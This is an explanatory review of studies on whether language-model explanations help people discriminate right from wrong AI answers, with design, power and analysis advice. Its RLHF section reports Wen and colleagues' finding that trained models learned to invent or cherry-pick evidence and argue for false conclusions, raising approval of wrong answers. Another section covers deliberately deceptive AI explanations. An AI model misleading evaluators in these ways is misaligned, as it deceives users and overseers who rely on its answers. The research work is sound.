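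Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015. In 2016 Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found it in other sciences too, when the unnecessary detail came from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. People still preferred good explanations to bad ones overall, so the ratings partly reflected content. But a language model can add accurate technical detail to any argument, and satisfaction ratings will partly measure that detail.

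People are also poor judges of how well they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge more for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since reported the same overestimation in experts and in children.

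Rozenblit and Keil tested knowledge that people thought they already had, not their understanding of a text they had just read. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the possibility that people also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, especially when it comes from a source they regard as an authority. That mistake would fit the misplaced sense of understanding that Palod and colleagues found with one-sided explanations.

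Ratings are therefore most likely to reflect content when the raters are experts and the questions are specific. Before a participant rates how well she understood an argument, researchers can ask her to restate it or to answer a question that depends on it. They should first record whether she accepted the AI's answer, because explaining the argument could change her mind.

### Experiments that change the explanation

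In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Three quarters of the participants also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had been asked to write neutrally, persuasively, or in the style of propaganda with logical fallacies. One of the propaganda texts described a woman "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The three kinds of explanation had fairly similar average lengths and reading levels.

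People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase for persuasive explanations was borderline, and reliance tapered off with propaganda. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Marusich and colleagues also found no sign that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra reliance did not help because much of it came on questions where the AI was wrong.

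Participants learned the right answer after every question, so a lack of feedback cannot explain this result. But they had only 20 test questions, and GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so a typical participant saw around six errors.

The experiment suggests that adding coherent reasons makes people more willing to accept a prediction, but that more forceful prose does not necessarily add to the effect. It is weaker evidence about fluency itself, because the neutral explanations were already well written and no participant saw the same reasons in clumsy prose. The propaganda prompt also asked for fallacies, which changed the arguments along with the tone, and some participants may have found the resulting explanations ridiculous.

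Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, compared honest and deceptive explanations written in a similar style. They had GPT-3 complete "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for news headlines and trivia statements, then selected one honest and one deceptive explanation for each. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. Each of 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Some saw only its verdict, and others also saw an explanation.

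A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more easily persuaded by a deceptive explanation.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. Part of the difference could instead come from the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

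Participants paid some attention to what the explanations said. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing when the verdict did not follow from the reasons given (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the effect of invalid reasoning was not statistically significant.

The materials also show how easily a study can mislabel an explanation. The study labels the trivia statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This item does not affect the results for headlines.

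### Whether training on human approval makes errors more convincing

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer convincing answers when they cannot check them, this training could make wrong answers more convincing.

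In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, with the story in front of them. The researchers tried two reward models, one built for this task and one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first and 9.4 with the second, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, with the rate rising from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second.

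The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. In a second task, ten students judged computer programs, and their acceptance of faulty ones rose by 18.3 points. The trained model wrote programs that were less readable but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. Harder-to-read code went along with more mistaken approvals, which supports the point that clear wording can help people find errors.

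A follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. It found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the stories. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

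Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and made other small changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not reappear. This seems to conflict with their statement that the missing information entirely explains that pattern. They re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

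Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates human raters who don't have time to check long documents. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong that incentive is in a normal setup.

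The human judgements that Wen and colleagues collected still stand, despite the critique of how the models were trained. People's acceptance of wrong answers rose by over 20 points after the training, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Researchers therefore cannot assume that measurements of reliance on one version of a model will hold for the next, even if both versions score the same on a test.

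### Controlling for fluency

Researchers can limit the influence of style by choosing right and wrong explanations that match in length, reading level and tone. Length matters because longer explanations can raise people's confidence without being more accurate. Tone includes greetings, hedges and phrases such as "without doubt". With only a few dozen explanations, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of a match, so researchers should report the size of each difference and decide beforehand how large a difference they will tolerate. If wrong explanations are longer or more hesitant than right ones in real use, matching makes the materials less like ordinary chatbot output.

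A more direct test uses rough, plain and polished versions of the same explanations, both right and wrong, with the same claims in the same order. A second person should relabel the claims in each version, because a model asked to polish a text may also correct an error or add one. Each participant sees only one version of any explanation, and the researchers calculate H and F for each level of polish.

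Suppose polishing the text raises the acceptance rate for correct explanations (H) from 60% to 70% and for incorrect ones (F) from 30% to 40%. Sensitivity (d′) stays at 0.78 while the criterion (c) falls from 0.14 to −0.14, so people have become readier to accept explanations but no better or worse at telling right from wrong. If F rises and H does not, polish has made errors harder to spot. If F falls and H stays the same, clearer wording has helped people find errors.

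A study can also include a condition that replaces the reasons with fluent text that only restates the answer. If people accept answers as readily with this text as with real explanations, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation more than to its argument.

When rewriting is impractical, researchers can ask a separate group to rate each explanation's fluency and include the ratings in the analysis. The raters should not know which explanations are right. Participants' own ratings are less useful, since someone who already believes an explanation may find it easier to read. The analysis can use a probit regression, which predicts acceptance on the same scale as d′:

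z(probability of accepting) = b₀ + b₁ × correct + b₂ × fluency + b₃ × correct × fluency

"Correct" is 1 for right explanations and 0 for wrong ones, and fluency is an explanation's fluency rating minus the average rating. The coefficient b₁ is d′ at average fluency, b₂ measures how much each extra point of fluency increases acceptance of wrong explanations, and b₃ measures how much each extra point changes d′.

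Researchers should report d′ both with and without this adjustment. If a model's right explanations read better than its wrong ones, people can properly use fluency as a cue, and the adjustment removes its contribution. For the user in the illustration, the adjustment would reduce d′ from 1.16 to 0.50 even before the language model took over the writing, although the higher figure correctly measured how well she told right outputs from wrong ones.

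## Designing a study that can detect a difference

In Palod and colleagues' results, two-sided explanations beat the answer alone by 0.38 in d′, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.88. Researchers can narrow that range by using more participants and questions. They also need to choose questions, errors and comparison conditions so that any difference they find comes from the explanations.

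### What participants can check

Some tasks let participants check the answer directly, as when a programmer runs a model's code. Others let them check only the explanation, as when a student follows a proof she could not have written. Sometimes they can check neither. For example, a reader who has never heard of adermatoglyphia, a condition in which people are born without fingerprints, cannot check a chatbot's answer about it or the reasons given.

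Explanations have the most room to help when participants can follow the reasoning but couldn't produce it themselves. If participants can check the answers on their own, d′ will already be high in the group that sees only answers, and explanations will seem to add nothing. If they can check neither the answers nor the explanations, d′ will probably stay near zero in every group, although c may shift as well-written explanations lead participants to accept more answers.

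People do not always use the checks available to them well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had. Before the main study, researchers can therefore tell a small pilot group that an explanation contains an error and ask them to find it. If hardly anyone can, careful reading will not raise d′ much in the main study.

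### Questions that most people get wrong

Difficult questions give people a reason to consult the AI, but they can make discrimination (d′) negative. Suppose 40% of people would answer a yes-or-no question correctly on their own. The AI's answer then matches the hunches of 40% of people when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. If people accept every answer that matches their hunch and half of those that don't, they accept 70% of right answers (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) and 80% of wrong ones (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), so d′ is −0.32. If 60% of people would answer correctly on their own, the same behavior gives a d′ of +0.32.

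Kim and colleagues used questions that fewer than half of their pilot group had answered correctly. People who saw only an answer accepted 67.2% of right answers and 78.2% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of −0.33. It is therefore more useful to compare d′ with explanations to d′ with the answer alone than to zero.

Researchers can also choose questions on which people's hunches are right about half the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 two-option questions on 90 students before its experiments. Average accuracy was 47%, and half the questions fell between 38% and 58%, though the full range was 19% to 88%.

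Ideally, each question appears with a right AI answer for some participants and a wrong one for others. If right and wrong answers come from different questions, participants can get a positive d′ by distrusting the AI whenever a question looks hard, without reading the explanations.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Researchers can collect errors that a model makes when answering questions, or they can ask it to defend a wrong answer. The second method produces a right and a wrong explanation for any question. Kim and colleagues used this method, with the same prompt wording for both kinds of explanation, and judged the results similar to what the model wrote when they only asked the question.

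Even so, three of their 12 wrong explanations, including the one about Brazil's population, contradicted themselves, and none of the right ones did. Models may contradict themselves more when they have to argue for a conclusion that the facts in their training data do not support. Jones and colleagues assigned models positions to defend in conversation and also found that some incorrect positions were hard to maintain coherently. When an error occurs naturally, the explanation is more likely to include the false fact behind the wrong answer, so it may be more consistent.

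When a model is asked to defend a wrong answer, contradictions in its explanation make the error easier to spot, but a confident tone may make it harder to spot. A prompt that asks why an answer is correct leaves little room for hedging, whereas the model might have sounded less sure if it had made the same error unprompted. Requested errors could therefore be easier or harder to detect overall than unprompted ones. Researchers can collect both kinds for a sample of questions and compare how often they contain hedges and contradictions.

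Palod and colleagues used both methods in one experiment. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers and traces occurred naturally, but the one-sided explanations were generated on request as defences. Differences between the traces and the one-sided explanations could therefore be partly due to how the errors arose.

Researchers can sometimes get natural errors without giving up the matched pairs. They can ask a model the same question many times and, where its answers vary, keep one right and one wrong response. This works only for questions the model answers inconsistently, and its errors on those may not be typical of its errors overall.

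Participants can also question a live model and see whatever errors it makes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a study of this kind by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public used a language model as a medical assistant in ten clinical scenarios. This design is closer to ordinary use, but researchers cannot set the number of errors, and people who phrase their questions differently may see different errors.

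Errors also go out of date. Kim and colleagues collected theirs from ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, and newer models are likely to answer some of the same questions correctly. The errors that newer models still make probably involve harder or more obscure material, and readers will be able to catch fewer of them by dividing one number by another. Studies that use old errors may therefore overstate how well people detect current ones. Researchers can ask a current model the same questions and report how many of the errors it repeats.

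### How often the AI is right

An even split of right and wrong AI answers is close to the most efficient for estimating d′. But people normally use models that are right much more than half the time, and they respond differently when errors are rare.

Most of the evidence comes from visual search. Three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, but the target appears in half the trials of a standard laboratory search task. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The targets, which included letters, medical abnormalities and items in simulated baggage, appeared in 1–30% of trials in one condition and 40–60% in the other. When targets were rarer, people's thresholds for reporting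 one rose by 1.80 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly (0.13 standard deviations). The shift in threshold may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

If wrong explanations behave like rare targets, people reading explanations from a mostly accurate model will have a lower c but about the same d′. A study with a 50% error rate would then estimate d′ fairly well but underestimate the share of wrong answers that people accept in everyday use.

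The low-prevalence effect can be large. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further, because voting magnifies an error that most people make. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

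An experiment with automated advice comes closer to the situation of someone reading an explanation. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between vehicles for 120 simulated missions, with advice from a system that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of them. Some participants also saw how the system had calculated its scores. Those who didn't see this rejected more of the good advice when the system was less reliable, while those who did see it didn't. Both groups accepted more of the wrong advice when the system was more reliable. An explanation may therefore do little to help people catch a reliable system's rare errors, even if it helps them use an unreliable one.

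Another problem with 50% accuracy is that, on yes-or-no questions, the AI does no better than a coin toss. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with automation than without it once its reliability falls below about 70–75%. Participants who realise how poor the AI is have good reason to ignore its answers.

A study can test whether an AI's error rate affects reliance by randomly assigning participants to an AI that is right 50% or 90% of the time and showing both groups some of the same wrong answers. Any difference in how often the groups accept those shared errors must then come from the other answers they saw or from what they knew about the AI. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, so participants who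 only judge explanations may catch errors that a busy user would miss.

### What participants know about the AI's accuracy

Kim and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. Without that information, c depends partly on how accurate people expect the AI to be from their own experience with chatbots. Researchers can measure this expectation by asking participants beforehand how many of the answers will be right.

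If a study tells participants how accurate the AI is, the figure should match the answers they will see. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, told people in one experiment that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. That figure combined the accuracy of two models, 87.9% and 62.5%, so it was too low for the first and too high for the second.

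Feedback has a stronger effect. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five questions with an adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the fifth conversation tested how far people still relied on the adviser. With feedback after each conversation, people relied 67% of the time on language models that had always been right and 21% of the time on those that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that a model's record made no difference.

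Even with feedback, people may adjust too little. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would value that chance at 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20, perhaps partly because participants had to write their own prompts and doubted they could.

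Feedback during practice can also affect the main task. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images people had to label, and either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when the feedback images contained 50%. A study of explanations that includes many errors in its practice questions may likewise make participants more suspicious than ordinary users.

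Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the effect of rare targets, which is another reason to give participants only as much feedback as users would get in practice.

### Comparison conditions

Every study of explanations needs a group that sees the AI's answers without explanations. Without this group, researchers can't tell how much of d′ comes from participants' own knowledge. Adding a group that gets no AI output shows whether the AI helps at all.

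The answers should be identical across conditions. In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, written explanations accompanied answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while heatmaps accompanied answers from a different model. Both models were right on six of ten puzzles, but one model's errors may have been easier to spot than the other's. An answer-only group for each model would have shown whether they were. If the two groups had different values of d′, the answers themselves would account for some of the difference between explanation formats.

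Researchers must also decide whether each participant sees one format or several. Showing everyone all the formats requires fewer people, because each person's responses can be compared across formats. But participants then notice when an explanation is missing. Kim and colleagues used this design, and 28 of their 308 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation. People who had never seen an explanation might not have found its absence suspicious.

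### Incentives, exclusions and preregistration

Participants who earn the same whatever they answer may accept everything to finish sooner, which raises acceptance rates for both accurate and inaccurate explanations and lowers d′. To discourage this, Palod and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct judgement. With equal bonuses, participants lose the same amount for accepting an inaccurate explanation as for rejecting an accurate one, which may not match the consequences in real use. A nurse who accepts a wrong dosage does more harm than one who double-checks a right one, so a study of such decisions could deduct more for wrong acceptances. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, though rarity affected performance more than reward when the two conflicted.

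Exclusion rules should not depend on how participants respond to the AI. Jones and colleagues excluded 17 of the 140 people in their first experiment. Fourteen failed easy attention checks given before any advice, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", two answered too quickly, and one admitted consulting outside sources. If a study used an obviously wrong AI answer as its attention check, it would exclude some of the people who overrely most. Researchers should report exclusions for each condition, since a tedious format may drive away careless readers and leave a more attentive group.

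Participants may also consult another chatbot, in which case their d′ partly measures that chatbot's ability. The answer-only group may then do suspiciously well on questions that the pilot group found hard. Anthis and colleagues blocked pasting into their study to discourage automated help.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers also register their prompts and the model's version and settings. The plan should name the main comparison. A study of five explanation formats allows ten pairwise comparisons, and a researcher who picks the most striking one after seeing the results is likely to overestimate the difference.

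### How many people and questions a study needs

The number of trials needed depends on the smallest difference in d′ that researchers want to detect. For two groups, each of which judges n right and n wrong answers:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [H(1 − H)/φ(z(H))² + F(1 − F)/φ(z(F))²] / difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. The function φ gives the height of the standard bell curve at a point.

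If people accept about 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the terms in square brackets are 1.74 and 1.57. To detect a difference of 0.3, n is 2 × 7.85 × 3.31 / 0.09, or about 580. Each condition needs 580 trials with right answers and 580 with wrong ones, or 145 people who each see four of each kind. The table shows what other sample sizes can achieve with the same eight questions per person.

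| People per condition | Chance of detecting a d′ difference of 0.3 | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% | 0.72 |
| 50 | 38% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 145 | 80% | 0.30 |

Palod and colleagues had 25 people per condition. None of their explanation formats differed from the answer alone by more than 0.41, which is below the 0.72 that a study of that size can reliably detect. Cohen and colleagues had 20 people per condition in two of their experiments and did no power analysis beforehand. Their participants answered ten questions each, so the detectable difference is almost the same, about 0.73 at these acceptance rates.

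Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 25 people per condition, an estimate has to exceed about 0.50 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least two thirds.

A study needs more people when the AI makes fewer errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and each person still sees eight answers, detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 385 people per condition instead of 145.

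All these figures assume that judgements are independent, but judgements by the same person are correlated. If people's true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the study needs about 190 people rather than 145.

Adding participants can't make up for using too few questions, because explanations may help a lot on one question and hardly at all on another. Suppose the effect of an explanation on acceptance, measured on the z scale, varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. With only four right and four wrong answers, this variation alone gives the difference in d′ a standard error of 0.21. Detecting a d′ difference of 0.3 with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.11, so no number of participants would be enough to draw conclusions about questions in general. With 40 right and 40 wrong answers, about 310 participants per condition would be enough, if each participant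 still judges four right and four wrong answers.

Researchers rarely know these standard deviations in advance, so many estimate them from a pilot and simulate the whole study. Kim and colleagues used a power analysis of pilot data to set a minimum of 300 participants. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) aimed for 90% power to detect a small change in attitudes, and its simulation suggested 500 people for each of four groups. That figure does not transfer directly to d′, but it gives a rough idea of how many participants are needed to detect small effects.

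### Testing the difference itself

Suppose two groups each judge 200 right and 200 wrong answers, one with explanations and the other without.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 70% | 0.04 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 58% | 0.11 |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 10 points and of wrong answers by 8. The first increase just passes the conventional threshold of 0.05 and the second just misses it, but the two are too similar to conclude that explanations increased acceptance of right answers alone. Discrimination rises only from 0.25 to 0.32, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.28 to 0.42.

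To find out whether explanations affect right and wrong answers differently, researchers have to test that difference directly. They can do this with a probit regression like the one for fluency, with the presence of an explanation in place of the fluency rating:

z(probability of accepting) = b₀ + b₁ × correct + b₂ × explanation + b₃ × correct × explanation + person + question

"Explanation" is 1 when participants see an explanation and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b₁ is d′ when participants see only the answer, b₂ is how much explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers, and b₃ is how much explanations change d′. The null hypothesis of the interaction test is that b₃ is zero.

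The last two terms are random effects. They account for some people accepting more answers than others and some answers being more believable, and they treat both people and questions as samples from larger populations. The model should also let d′ vary between people and the effect of explanations vary between questions. Otherwise, the analysis treats explanations as working equally well on every question, and the p-value for b₃ may be too small. Kim and colleagues included random effects for the overall levels of people and questions but not for these differences.

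The interaction test measures discrimination only if the outcome is acceptance. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of the AI's answers from 60% to 70% when they are right and from 50% to 60% when they are wrong, so that d′ barely changes. On yes-or-no questions, people's own accuracy then rises from 60% to 70% when the AI is right and falls from 50% to 40% when it is wrong. An analysis of accuracy would show a strong interaction, but only because people accept more answers, right or wrong. Kim and colleagues report a significant interaction between explanations and AI correctness, but their outcome is accuracy, so the result does not show that explanations changed discrimination.

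If the interaction is not significant, researchers should report the confidence interval for b₃ and say whether it excludes differences large enough to matter.

### A checklist for published studies

| What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Whether participants could check the answers or the reasoning | With the answer alone, d′ is already high; or it is near zero in every condition |
| How often people get the questions right without AI | The answer-only group accepts more wrong answers than right ones |
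| How the researchers obtained the errors | The paper does not give the prompt or model version, or only the wrong explanations contradict themselves |
| How often the AI was right, and what participants knew about this | The paper uses acceptance rates from a 50% system to predict everyday use |
| An answer-only condition with the same answers | Each explanation format comes from a different model |
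| Payment and exclusions | Pay does not depend on accuracy, or the rules exclude people for accepting wrong answers |
| The number of wrong-answer trials and of different questions | Many people judge the same few questions |
| A test of whether d′ changed | The paper compares a significant result for right answers with a non-significant one for wrong answers |
| Random effects for people and questions | The analysis treats every judgement as independent |
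| A confidence interval for the change in d′ | The paper concludes that there was no effect from a wide interval around zero |

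## What studies of language model explanations have found

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Their systems predated ChatGPT, but researchers studying language models still have to determine whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination, or d′) or only makes them accept more answers.

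Few of these studies report d′, but readers can calculate it whenever a paper gives separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The 95% intervals for changes in d′ are rough because they treat every judgement as independent.

### Explanations and sources for factual questions

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight questions with an AI's help. The AI's answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Each person saw every combination once.

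| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Because most people get these questions wrong, d′ starts below zero, and the baseline for comparison is −0.33.

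Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. They raised d′ by 0.17, but this increase could easily be chance (interval −0.14 to 0.48). Sources raised d′ by nearly 0.5 (interval 0.19 to 0.78). In their own analysis, Kim and colleagues likewise found that the effect of sources on agreement with the AI differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but they report no such difference for explanations.

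Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and those of wrong answers 5.51. With sources, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44, so participants could distinguish them to some extent.

Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones does not always lead to more correct decisions. If acceptance rates stayed the same, people would make more correct judgements with explanations alone than with sources alone for any AI that is right more than about 75% of the time. People accept more of the AI's right answers when they see explanations, and an AI this accurate gives few wrong ones.

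Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, like the one about Brazil's population, and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. This suggests some readers noticed the contradictions. But participants usually accepted answers that the accompanying text disproved, although Kim and colleagues had expected most people to be able to spot the problem. The comparison rests on only three questions, whose wrong answers may have been less believable to begin with. A stronger test would give some participants a consistent explanation and others an inconsistent one for the same wrong answer.

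Participants opened a link in 26% of the cases where links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 always did. When participants opened a link, they accepted 81.7% of right answers and 63.0% of wrong ones (d′ = 0.57). When they did not, they accepted 74.8% of right answers and 75.8% of wrong ones (d′ = −0.03). Since participants chose whether to click, some of the difference in d′ may be because more careful people clicked more often.

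The links were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they tended to give accurate information even when the AI's answer was wrong. Several participants wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected the AI's answer because it had no links. Invented or irrelevant links would easily mislead people who judge answers this way.

### What the model's confidence reveals and readers miss

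Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the tasks included multiple-choice and short-answer questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers could compare people's estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned to the options.

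The study measured two gaps between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence did. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that was missing from their explanations.

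In a second experiment, the researchers varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence reliably predicts whether the answer is right, which may not be true for every model or task. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 how likely each answer to a law-test question was to be right, and it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

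### Picture puzzles and law-test questions

Cohen and colleagues first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox". In the current version, they emphasise that the value of explanations depends on the task.

In one task, participants saw a grid of shapes with one panel missing and chose the missing panel from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 people answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from another model.

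| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate but not more confident, while reading its explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. The explanations also did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The study looked at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right in these cases, participants chose the right answer 64.8% of the time before the explanation and 62.0% after it. When the AI was wrong, they chose the right answer 33.7% of the time both before and after. With only 27 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

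A second puzzle experiment compared five groups of 20 people. When the AI was wrong, those who read Claude's explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. The differences between the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055), and the explanation and probability groups saw mistakes from different models, so the experiment does not establish that the explanations hid the AI's errors.

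Cohen and colleagues call this measure error recovery. It counts only cases where people chose the right answer, so someone who rejected the AI's wrong panel but picked another wrong one counts as a failure. Recovery therefore does not show how many wrong AI answers people accepted, especially when there are eight options to choose from.

The people who saw probabilities solved 60.5% of the puzzles. They would have solved 69.5% if they had taken the AI's answer whenever its probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next option's, and otherwise kept their own.

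The results were very different for multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. Eighty participants got answers from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten questions.

| What participants saw | Right AI answers accepted | Right answer chosen when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
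| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its errors. They were also the only group to score above the AI's 60%.

The paper does not give F, the share of wrong answers people accepted, but its other figures strongly suggest that people who saw explanations were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People with ChatGPT-5's explanations chose the right answer 47.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, so they accepted its wrong answer at most 52.5% of the time. Their d′ was therefore at least 1.17. To match that, people who saw only the answer would have had to accept fewer than 20% of wrong answers. Random guessing among four options would produce 25%, and a rate below 20% is hard to believe of people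 who accepted 62.5% of right answers.

The gain in recovery is less certain than the gain in agreement. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Their percentages correspond to 22, 28, 29 and 38 recoveries out of 80 in the four groups. A chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about .07 across all four groups, and about .01 when comparing ChatGPT-5's explanations with the answer alone.

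### Whether readers can verify the answer

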